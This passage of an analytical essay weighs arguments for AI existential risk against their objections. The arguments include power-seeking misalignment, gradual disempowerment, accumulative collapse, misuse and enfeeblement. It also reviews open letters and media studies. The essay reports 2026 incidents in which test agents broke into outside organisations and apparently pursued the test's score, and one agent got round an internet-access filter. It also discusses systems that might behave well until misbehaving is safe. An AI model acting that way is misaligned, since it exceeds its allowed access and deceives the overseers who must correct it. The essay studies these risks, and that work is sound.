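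The best objection is that people would notice smaller failures first and correct them. Carlsmith gives premise 5 a probability of only 40% partly for this reason. Nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors, and most societies have avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. Even a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the disempowerment of humanity.

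He replies that correction can fail even when the warnings are clear. AI systems might improve too quickly for people to learn from each failure, and companies that pay for safety might lose business to those that don't. A system with long-term goals might also behave well for years, until being caught would have few consequences. That would be a problem for both sides, because we could then learn little about the system's goals from its good behaviour. There were already some warnings in 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The two sides disagree about whether people respond to such incidents well enough.

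### Obsolescence and gradual disempowerment

The translator who loses her clients to an AI model fears that nobody will need her. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry to humanity as a whole. In their argument, people could lose power even if no AI system ever tried to take it:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
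2. They do so partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes the others worse.
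6. People may eventually be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and even struggle to stay alive.

Most of the argument rests on the second half of premise 2. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which farmers, drivers and baristas supply because customers can pay for it. Most customers can pay because they do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If companies came to prefer AI workers, most people would lose their main source of income and, with it, much of their influence over what companies produce.

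States depend on people in similar ways. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated and healthy, since they will earn more. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd, and it needs most people to obey the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies with today's "rentier states", which are funded largely by oil and similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If machines also did the policing, the government would have less to fear from a revolt.

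The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have always spread, but a community that adopts a destructive enough idea tends to fail, and the idea disappears with it. AI systems could write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves, so an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues think these three systems could make each other worse just as easily as they could keep each other in check. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more of them. The obvious remedies can also move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them.

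The argument goes beyond the popular fear here. A generous income and a respected hobby might satisfy the translator, but not Kulveit and colleagues. They call it "relative disempowerment" when people remain rich but lose their say in what the economy and government do, and "absolute disempowerment" when people can't meet their basic needs. Rising pay wouldn't be reassuring either, because in one simple model they present, wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do every task.

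Jedlička (2026) makes the most direct objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that both Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows things down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, protest and change their minds, so a forecast of a society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition" doesn't resemble much of history.

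That is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest and give two reasons why it might fail. A state with powerful AI could predict and prevent unrest, and companies or countries that held back would lose out to those that didn't. But the first reason applies mainly once AI does the policing. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the years before that, when governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a strike can stop a factory. He doesn't conclude that the future will be safe. By "social singularity" he means a rupture that people cause because they expect advanced AI to arrive, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail.

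The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes. That is true, but it means that no existing country shows what happens when a state needs neither its citizens' work nor their taxes.

Their final step, from disempowerment to possible extinction, has the least support. They suggest that AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, and that markets might stop supplying some necessities. This could be disastrous for many people, but it doesn't explain how nobody anywhere would be able to grow food, which is the kind of explanation Sienicki and Sienicki ask for.

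### Collapse, accumulated damage and misuse

The popular fear of collapse is that everything will stop working at once, either because the machines fail or because someone uses them as weapons. Each possibility has a risk argument behind it, and neither argument depends on an AI system having goals of its own.

Kasirzadeh makes the first. She contrasts the "decisive" view, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one:

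1. AI causes many disruptions, none of which would destroy a society by itself.
2. These disruptions affect one another through the economy, politics and the military, and weaken society's ability to recover.
3. Once society is fragile enough, a modest shock can set off a chain of failures.
4. The resulting collapse is permanent.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual and accumulative loss of control as one category, and follows a path from lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. The two are worth keeping apart, though, because the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe may run very efficiently while no longer serving people, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario institutions break down.

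The scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants help people make decisions and keep them company, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. She calls this scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement.

The trouble begins with fake videos and propaganda tailored to each person, which have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. People can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is real. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves, and AI systems single out some groups for unfair scrutiny.

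The economy is in no condition to absorb a shock. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technology and finance. (Kasirzadeh made up these figures for a thought experiment, so they aren't forecasts.)

Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and the crash leads to riots. Because people no longer trust what they hear, governments struggle to restore order. AI systems, including those in hospitals and communication networks, make more mistakes in these unfamiliar conditions. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and they drift into regional conflicts that grow into larger wars. At this point, Kasirzadeh says, recovery is extremely difficult and the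 collapse may be irreversible.

Kasirzadeh argues that the years before the attack matter more than the attack itself, because a healthier society could have repaired the grids and carried on. Popular stories of collapse usually concentrate on the attack. If Kasirzadeh is right, work on ordinary problems such as fraud, unemployment and privacy also reduces existential risk, though many people on both sides of the AI debate treat the two as separate subjects.

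Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted the whole world. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread everywhere, but economies recovered from it, and the same connections helped scientists to share data and companies to distribute vaccines. Her argument therefore gives a good reason to expect a wider collapse than in the past, but a much weaker reason to expect a permanent one.

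Jedlička's criticism also applies here. When citizens in Kasirzadeh's account resist surveillance, governments respond with more surveillance, so even resistance makes things worse. That can happen, but voters and courts have also made governments stop surveilling people.

The argument from misuse is simpler:

1. AI gives people expert help with making biological weapons or attacking computer systems.
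2. Some of them want to cause mass harm.
3. At least one gets past the available defences.
4. The damage is enough to bring down a society, or to kill nearly everyone.

A perfectly obedient system could make this danger worse. The popular fear wrongly treats premises 3 and 4 as one, since a society may survive a successful attack. A biological attack could more plausibly cause extinction than a cyberattack, because a disease can spread by itself, while a cyberattack would have to cause deaths indirectly.

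Critics reply that instructions are not enough to make a weapon, because someone with a design for a dangerous molecule still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. As a warning, Kasirzadeh cites researchers at a drug company who looked into using AI to design substances similar to the nerve agent VX, but such designs would still have to be produced. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. Still, defenders have to stop every serious attempt, because an attacker only has to succeed once. The objection therefore gives more reason to think a disaster is less likely than to think it would be less severe.

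### Alienation, inhumanity and human dignity

The father who worries that his children will stop thinking and making friends doesn't need an argument about catastrophe. What he fears would be bad for his children even if every other family were unaffected. But there is an argument that begins with losses like these and ends with the whole of society. Writers on AI risk call the problem enfeeblement:

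1. AI can do more and more of people's thinking for them, and offer them company at any hour.
2. People learn skills mostly because they need them, and keep them by using them.
3. If they rely on AI instead, many of them will lose those skills or never learn them.
4. When a whole society has lost a skill, few people are left to teach it.
5. So people may become unable to run their own affairs, or to tell when an AI system is running them badly.

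Every generation so far has had to teach the next how to keep civilisation going. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people will lose the incentive to learn this if machines can do it for them. He uses Forster's story as one of his examples.

Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss can begin before AI can do the work, through what they call "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect AI to do a job in ten years, fewer will train for it, and companies will spend less on training. The resulting shortage of skilled people then increases the need for AI.

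They see similar pressure in friendship. AI companions can offer something close to unlimited patience and affection, which most people can't get from other humans. Once enough of someone's friends spend their evenings with AI companions, that person has a harder time finding human company. These are the father's fears, but premises 4 and 5 go further than he does. The argument fails if enough people keep the important skills, even if his own children don't.

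People have worried before that tools would make them stupid. Plato has Socrates complain that writing will weaken memory, and calculators did not end mathematics. Kulveit and colleagues answer that someone with a calculator still has to know which sum to do, whereas AI can increasingly decide that too. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people will let every skill go. Many still run and play chess, although cars are faster and computers play better. Researchers have started to measure how far people do lose skills.

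The loan applicant whose bank treats her as a data point has a different complaint, and it would stand even if AI never weakened anyone. It can be put as a moral argument:

1. People have a claim to be treated as persons, which includes being able to explain themselves and to hear reasons for decisions that matter to them.
2. An institution that leaves such decisions to a program, with nobody able to listen or overrule it, ignores that claim.
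3. It therefore wrongs people even when the decision is correct and does them no other harm.

The moral argument behind this complaint concerns what the bank owes its customers. A popular version blames the machine for being cold, but a warmer chatbot wouldn't meet the bank's obligation. The main objection is that a program may treat the applicant more fairly than human officials, who can be rude, tired or prejudiced. That is often a good reason to use a program, but the bank could still employ someone with the time to hear her appeal and the power to change the result. The moral argument therefore supports rules about how institutions use AI, and gives no reason to avoid AI altogether.

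The argument closest to the fear of inhumanity, in Cave and Dihal's narrower sense, is Leo XIV's warning that wanting to improve human beings may lead people to rank lives. That is also a claim about dignity rather than a prediction of deaths.

### Would a dehumanised humanity count as an existential catastrophe?

People might survive in comfort for thousands of years but no longer think for themselves, care much for one another or decide anything important. Whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Bostrom includes both the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord defines one as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

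The imagined future, like Bostrom's "false utopia", meets both definitions if the loss is permanent. A century in which most people preferred chatbots to friends would not qualify if later generations went back to preferring friends.

It's harder to say what makes such a loss permanent. Carlsmith points out that a future can be open to people who would never choose it, just as he could jump out of a window but won't. In the imagined society, anyone could switch off the machines tomorrow and start learning again. Humanity has lost very little if its potential is the best future it could still choose, but it may have lost nearly everything if its potential also depends on what people are likely to choose. Ord deliberately leaves this question open.

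Both definitions also allow for successors to humans. Bostrom's covers all intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Ord counts new kinds of moral agents as part of "humanity". If AI systems went on to live wonderful lives, the dehumanisation of every human being might not be an existential catastrophe under either definition. Someone who thinks it should count as one cares about human beings in particular, as the father does, and not only about how much good the future contains.

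Ord also describes an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". A slow decline might not have a decisive moment, and Kasirzadeh argues that gradual routes to catastrophe should count too. It seems odd for a permanent loss to count only if it happens quickly.

Carlsmith thinks humanity might one day be right to share power with AI, provided that people choose this knowingly and freely. In the imagined future, millions of people each chose a convenient assistant or companion without choosing the overall result. Their consent to using a product therefore isn't enough to show that humanity has accepted what follows.

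### Two general objections and the replies

Some critics think most arguments of this kind are too speculative to guide policy. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the peer-reviewed literature on AI and existential risk to identify its assumptions. On 27 September 2024 they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 records, of which 81 papers remained after they removed duplicates and screened the abstracts and full texts. At least two of the three authors read each of the 81.

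Many of these papers treated AI as a competitor of humans and judged its progress by games and tests. A large share linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them, so the popular story of a machine that wakes up also has defenders in academic journals. Estimates of dates and probabilities were very common, and Bareis and colleagues think that such numbers make guesses look objective. Hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, money, laws and politics on which AI depends. The review concludes that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise.

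One of the exceptions it praises is the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against an intelligence explosion. He says the idea assumes a long period of accelerating growth, while research tends to become harder as the easy discoveries run out, and hardware eventually meets physical limits. This is a serious problem for Good's argument but less of one for Carlsmith's, because Carlsmith says he relies less than other writers on rapid self-improvement, and he allows until 2070 for the systems to be developed.

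The review is good evidence that many published papers treat consciousness carelessly and say little about politics, but weaker evidence about the best arguments. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases don't cover every view in the field, and they cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and other work without peer review dominate this debate. Carlsmith, for example, published his argument as a report. The search was done before Kulveit and colleagues' paper came out in January 2025, and Kasirzadeh's was then still a preprint. Both papers are largely about the economic and political conditions that the review finds missing elsewhere.

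The review also uses phrases such as "a considerable proportion" instead of counting how many papers make each mistake. Some of its questions are about tone, or about whether the authors have an interest in drawing attention to AI. Those are fair reasons for suspicion, but a writer with a dramatic style and a financial interest may still be right. Carlsmith does fairly well on the questions about substance. He discusses commercial incentives and the billions of dollars needed to build a chip factory, and he asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly".

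In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Companies first have to turn a new method into products, and people then have to reorganise their work around it. Factory owners waited decades for the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories.

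Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control during those decades through fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They doubt that anyone would give a paperclip-maximising system control of important resources before it had proved reliable in less important jobs. They take other dangers seriously, including inequality and the concentration of power, and recommend making society more resilient instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

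One reply is that AI companies could keep improving their systems quickly even if hospitals and banks were slow to adopt them. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that faster research would bring sudden power over the outside world, because new systems would still have to be tried out in the real world. The two sides could test part of this disagreement by measuring how much AI speeds up research and how quickly the results reach other industries.

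Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to Carlsmith depends on whether good behaviour in small jobs predicts good behaviour in large ones. It usually does for machines, but it might not for a system that could tell small jobs from large ones and had a reason to wait for a large one before misbehaving. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for. Carlsmith also expects tests to catch many failures, but not all of them.

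Slow adoption doesn't refute the arguments about gradual harm. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could take decades, and they expect competition to weaken the human control that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. "Normal" technologies such as factory machinery have also changed who holds power. Even Carlsmith's deadline left almost fifty years for AI to spread.

### Fears without arguments and arguments without fears

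No good argument supports the fear of a hostile robot. The closest real case is probably "Sydney", a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and sometimes gave users manipulative or hostile replies. Kulveit and colleagues report that people could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This shows that a chatbot can produce hostile text, but not that the chatbot hated anyone or that hatred would make a system more capable of taking over.

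The idea that AI will become dangerous when it becomes conscious is no better supported. A machine that feels nothing could plan just as well as a conscious one, so looking for signs of consciousness is the wrong way to tell whether a machine is dangerous. A conscious machine would still raise questions about how we should treat it, and Carlsmith thinks these are important.

Some of the more careful arguments have no well-known story to go with them. None of Cave and Dihal's four fears is about a government losing its reason to listen to taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI might write laws too complicated for people to understand without its help, or that culture might come to favour ideas that machines can easily pass on. These scenarios are hard to make frightening because they have no villain and most people might be getting richer for a long time.

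| Fear | Nearest argument | Where they part | Main objection | Basis for the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprising | Misaligned AI seeks power (Carlsmith) | The machine seeks power because it is useful, without hatred or consciousness | People would correct smaller failures first | Kasirzadeh traces takeover arguments to Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good |
| Obsolescence | Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | An income would not restore people's influence | People would resist while institutions still needed them (Jedlička) | Interpretation |
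| Societal collapse | Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Years of damage matter more than the final shock | Societies have recovered from past collapses | Interpretation |
| Societal collapse | Misuse in biology and cyberattack | A successful attack may still be survivable | Attackers need materials and skill, and defenders have AI too | Interpretation |
| Alienation and the loss of capacities | Enfeeblement | Society as a whole must lose skills that it can't recover | People adapted to earlier tools and keep skills they value | Interpretation |
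| Inhumanity and being treated as a data point | A moral claim about dignity | The wrong lies in how people treat one another, and nobody has to die | Programs may be fairer than human officials, and improving people need not mean ranking them | Interpretation |

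## How warnings and incidents became news

Few people who fear AI have read Carlsmith or Kulveit and colleagues. They are more likely to have seen a much shorter version of the arguments in a headline, alongside a list of famous names or news of something that went wrong at an AI company.

### The open letters, 2015 to 2026

The first widely signed warning, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was mildly worded. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, suggested that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and asked for research on how to gain such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The letter doesn't mention extinction, lost jobs or replacement.

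The letter was more notable for who signed it than for what it said. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge announced it on 11 January, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories, including all three founders of DeepMind. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed it, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought superintelligence might kill everyone, and Yann LeCun, who has since become one of the best-known critics of that idea. They could all sign because calling for research didn't commit them to any view of how bad the pitfalls were.

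The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, asked for much more. It called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories refused. Musk signed again, and the letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, but no major laboratory paused.

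Four questions in the letter set out what its supporters feared. One was about propaganda, one was about losing control of civilisation, and two were about obsolescence: whether we should automate all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Its references include both Carlsmith's report and a paper on the harms of language models that Timnit Gebru co-wrote, so it drew on two groups of critics who often disagree.

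Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about extinction. Those who signed it agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

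The pause letter described the problem as systems that nobody could reliably control, blamed a race between laboratories, and proposed a pause as the remedy. The May statement included only the problem. The organisers wanted it short because, as the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains, people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. A statement with no cause or remedy is also easy for the head of an AI company to sign, since it doesn't blame the company or ask it to do anything in particular.

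The next large campaign came on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The supporters included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Richard Branson and Kate Bush. The institute also listed as supporters some AI company executives and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not the heads of those three companies.

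The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* combines both kinds of fear. It lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" first, then losses of freedom, dignity and control, and later extinction. One campaign site showed 71,390 signatures at one point, and the institute's own site has since shown 134,015. Such totals are better evidence of a campaign's success in recruiting than of public opinion, which polls measure more directly.

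*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, focused more on the fear of dehumanisation. The institute's summary warns of a future in which companies "replace humans in ever more roles" and unaccountable institutions hold the power. The organisations behind it include a teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as groups such as Pause AI that campaign about the risk of human extinction.

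The loss of human roles was prominent in March 2023, absent that May, and back by 2025. The change in allies probably explains some of this. A teachers' union has reason to care about replacement and a church group about dignity, but neither has special knowledge of whether a superintelligent system would kill everyone. A coalition that large needs a text that covers each member's fear, so the father who worries about his children and chatbots could have signed the 2026 declaration without thinking about extinction.

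Two more warnings in 2026, "Pacing the Frontier" in July and "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September, were about the speed of AI development. By the time the second appeared, there were accidents to cite as evidence.

### The incidents of 2026 and a resignation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. It had meant to isolate the agents, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

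METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would be scored.

Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly, going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

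These incidents are good evidence of misalignment, though on a small scale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face resemble Wiener's machine that learns war games and wins on points, because they apparently pursued a high score more than the purpose of the test. The evidence would be stronger if hacking hadn't been their task, but OpenAI hadn't intended them to hack a real company.

The incidents don't clearly show a loss of control, since OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew what they had done, and it stopped the affected training run in September. But a company can't correct behaviour it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, the incidents are a reason to lower our estimate of C_control, the human side of the comparison. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if agents tried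 to survive a determined attempt to switch them off.

Failures at two companies within a few months also make it hard to blame one careless team. But the Anthropic cases happened partly because people had configured the tests badly, the sort of mistake engineers usually learn to avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite these incidents as small failures from which an industry learns, and Carlsmith as clear warnings that companies might ignore because of competition.

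The story that reached the most people was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, who announced it on X on 8 September. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of this decade. Zeteo's copy of the post showed 24.1 million views two days later.

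Other researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI followed with their own warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who did early work on training models from human feedback, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano had signed the first open letter in 2015 as a graduate student. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning.

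Coxon's post is evidence of what his colleagues believe, since he was in a position to know, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. People who work on pretraining can see unusually well how fast models are improving, but the work doesn't give them a tested method for predicting whether a future model will kill people.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" four days after Coxon resigned. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

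The warnings apparently continued into the winter. *We Did Warn You*, a satirical blog post by therandomarchivist, reports that on 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, while Amodei published a second part of his essay. The post is a poor source for these details because it is satire and consists mostly of a fictional radio broadcast to the survivors of 2031.

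### How often extinction appears in the news

A reader who followed only these episodes might think that the press writes about little except extinction. Researchers who have counted find otherwise.

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz made an early attempt in "Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence" (2017), which covered 30 years of the *New York Times*. They found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009 and had been more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. Worries about losing control of AI had grown in the later years, as had worries about ethics and jobs, but so had hopes for healthcare and education. Their data end before the current generation of chatbots, so the study is now a record of how the subject looked before most people had used one. (Horvitz also signed the 2015 letter.)

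Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the largest recent count of news articles describing harms from AI, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by national news outlets in 27 countries, and used the language model GPT-4o to find and summarise any harm each article described. The model found harms in 16,312 articles and sorted them into categories that two of the researchers had developed by hand on a sample of 1,060.

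| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, political deception, damage to journalism |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Lost privacy, discrimination, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, harm to mental health, loss of creativity and human contact |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Abusive sexual images, violent material, help with weapons |
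| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control, misalignment |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Use of energy and water, mining |

An article could count under several headings. Among articles that reported some harm, about a quarter covered economic harm, more than three times as many as covered existential risk. Existential risk appeared in slightly less than 3% of the whole sample. That category includes loss of control and misalignment, so the share for extinction itself must be lower.

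The cognitive category, which covers the fear that AI makes people less human and includes most of the father's worries, appeared almost twice as often as the existential category.

The small differences in the table are less reliable than the large ones. GPT-4o agreed only moderately with the human coders, scoring 0.60 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers dropped the categories it handled worst. In some of the remaining categories, the human coders disagreed with more than a third of GPT-4o's assignments. Errors of this size could easily reverse the order of content safety and existential risk, but they could hardly close a gap of seven to one. The researchers could also download only about 26% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers with paywalls may be underrepresented.

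Outlets with a right-wing bias reported existential risk somewhat more often (9.1%) than those with a left-wing bias (6.8%). Europe and the Middle East had the highest regional share (9.0%), and Africa had the lowest.

The same three researchers published a second paper that year, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It starts from 31,252 articles and finds harms in 12,385. The paper is a separate analysis but probably not independent evidence, because its articles come from the same database and months as the first paper's, after similar searches and filters, so many of them are very likely the same.

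The main difference is in the categories, which come from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. Extinction has no category of its own there and falls under failures and limitations of AI systems, along with everyday problems such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. About a fifth of the American articles mentioned something in that group. This figure combines very different problems, so it doesn't measure the share of news about dangerous AI. In the paper's examples, right-wing American outlets wrote about the annihilation of humankind, while left-wing ones wrote about systems that don't work properly.

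The second paper also found relatively little coverage of over-reliance and lost human agency, at 9.3% of articles. The first paper's figure was 14.2%, but its category was broader and included harm to mental health. GPT-4o's coding matched the human coding much more closely in the second paper, scoring 0.90, perhaps because the model had only seven categories to choose from.

Article counts don't show how people use what they read. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) drew on interviews as well as 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts made by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. The researchers kept only the sentences in the articles that were close to a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot". A program then represented each word as a point in space, with words used in similar ways close together, and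 identified clusters of words as themes.

The result identifies themes more than it ranks worries. On Twitter, one theme groups "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out". The closest newspaper themes cover science fiction and dystopia, and campaigns against autonomous weapons. There are dozens of others, including surgery, banking and robot vacuum cleaners.

Anthis and colleagues also held 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Thirteen people took part both times. Those who discussed the ethics of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its dangers, and seldom weighed one against the other. One man said he would "switch off completely" when he heard a word like "catastrophic". The researchers recruited people who had signed up for AI events on LinkedIn, and one researcher coded all the interviews. The interviews are therefore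 more useful as examples of how professionals think than as a measure of how common those views are.

All of these samples end before 2025. The share of news about loss of control may well have risen after the attack on Hugging Face, and it very likely rose in September 2026, at least for a few weeks.

### Why the warnings spread

Real events explain part of the spread of these warnings, but the timing fits 2026 much better than 2023. The pause letter came out eight days after GPT-4, and millions of people had been trying ChatGPT since the previous November. They had seen a machine that could write, which was a reason to worry about jobs or homework, but nothing had happened that looked like the start of an extinction. In 2026, a series of break-ins occurred before Coxon resigned, so his readers could connect his warning with something that had already gone wrong.

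Expert authority explains more of what happened in May 2023. Yudkowsky had been saying for about two decades that AI might kill everyone, but general newspapers had given him little attention. When Hinton, Bengio and the heads of two leading laboratories signed a one-sentence warning about the same danger, it became international news. The Los Angeles Times headline, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), mentioned the signatories before the danger. Authority had less effect on the rest of the debate, because experts such as LeCun said the opposite and reporters could quote both sides.

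Fear only partly explains which AI risks make the news. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, argues that a frightening story attracts a larger audience than a happy one, and that the internet has made matters worse by removing any requirement for expertise. If fear were the only factor, extinction should be the most common AI risk in the news, but it is near the bottom of Allaham and colleagues' table. Editors also look for stories that are close to their readers, such as a lost job or a fake video of a candidate.

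Newspapers' love of disaster shows more clearly in how they word the warnings they report. The quotation from Christiano concerned a loss of control, which needn't kill anyone, but it appeared under a headline about human extinction. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which Zeteo's headline changed to "very soon". Campaigners also exaggerate warnings in their headlines. The May 2023 statement said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority alongside nuclear war, but the press release's headline put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", a stronger claim.

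Organised advocacy clearly helped these warnings become news. The Future of Life Institute ran three of the campaigns described above and endorsed the 2026 declaration, and the Center for AI Safety ran the other. Without them, many of the signatories would probably have voiced the same worries separately, in interviews and articles, and fewer people would have noticed. But the campaigns depended on prominent people, such as Nobel laureates, being willing to sign, and the most widely read warning of 2026 began with one man's posts about leaving his job.

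A warning can also spread in a form that defeats its purpose. Anthis and colleagues describe how "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may reach investors as only "superintelligence is coming". Their main example is Altman, who has said Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They offer this as a plausible mechanism and didn't measure how often it happens.

### Are the warnings marketing?

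The most common suspicion about the warnings is that AI companies profit from them. Lewis says companies and commentators have found that talk of apocalypse wins them attention. The Los Angeles Times raised the possibility of a marketing ploy in May 2023, on the day the extinction statement came out. The suspicion is stronger when someone explains how the companies would profit.

A company that says its product could end civilisation also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. An investor who thinks the danger is exaggerated may still conclude that the product will be very valuable. The company risks little by giving the warning, because the disaster lies in the future and nobody can sue over it. The warning may also draw attention away from harm the company is doing now.

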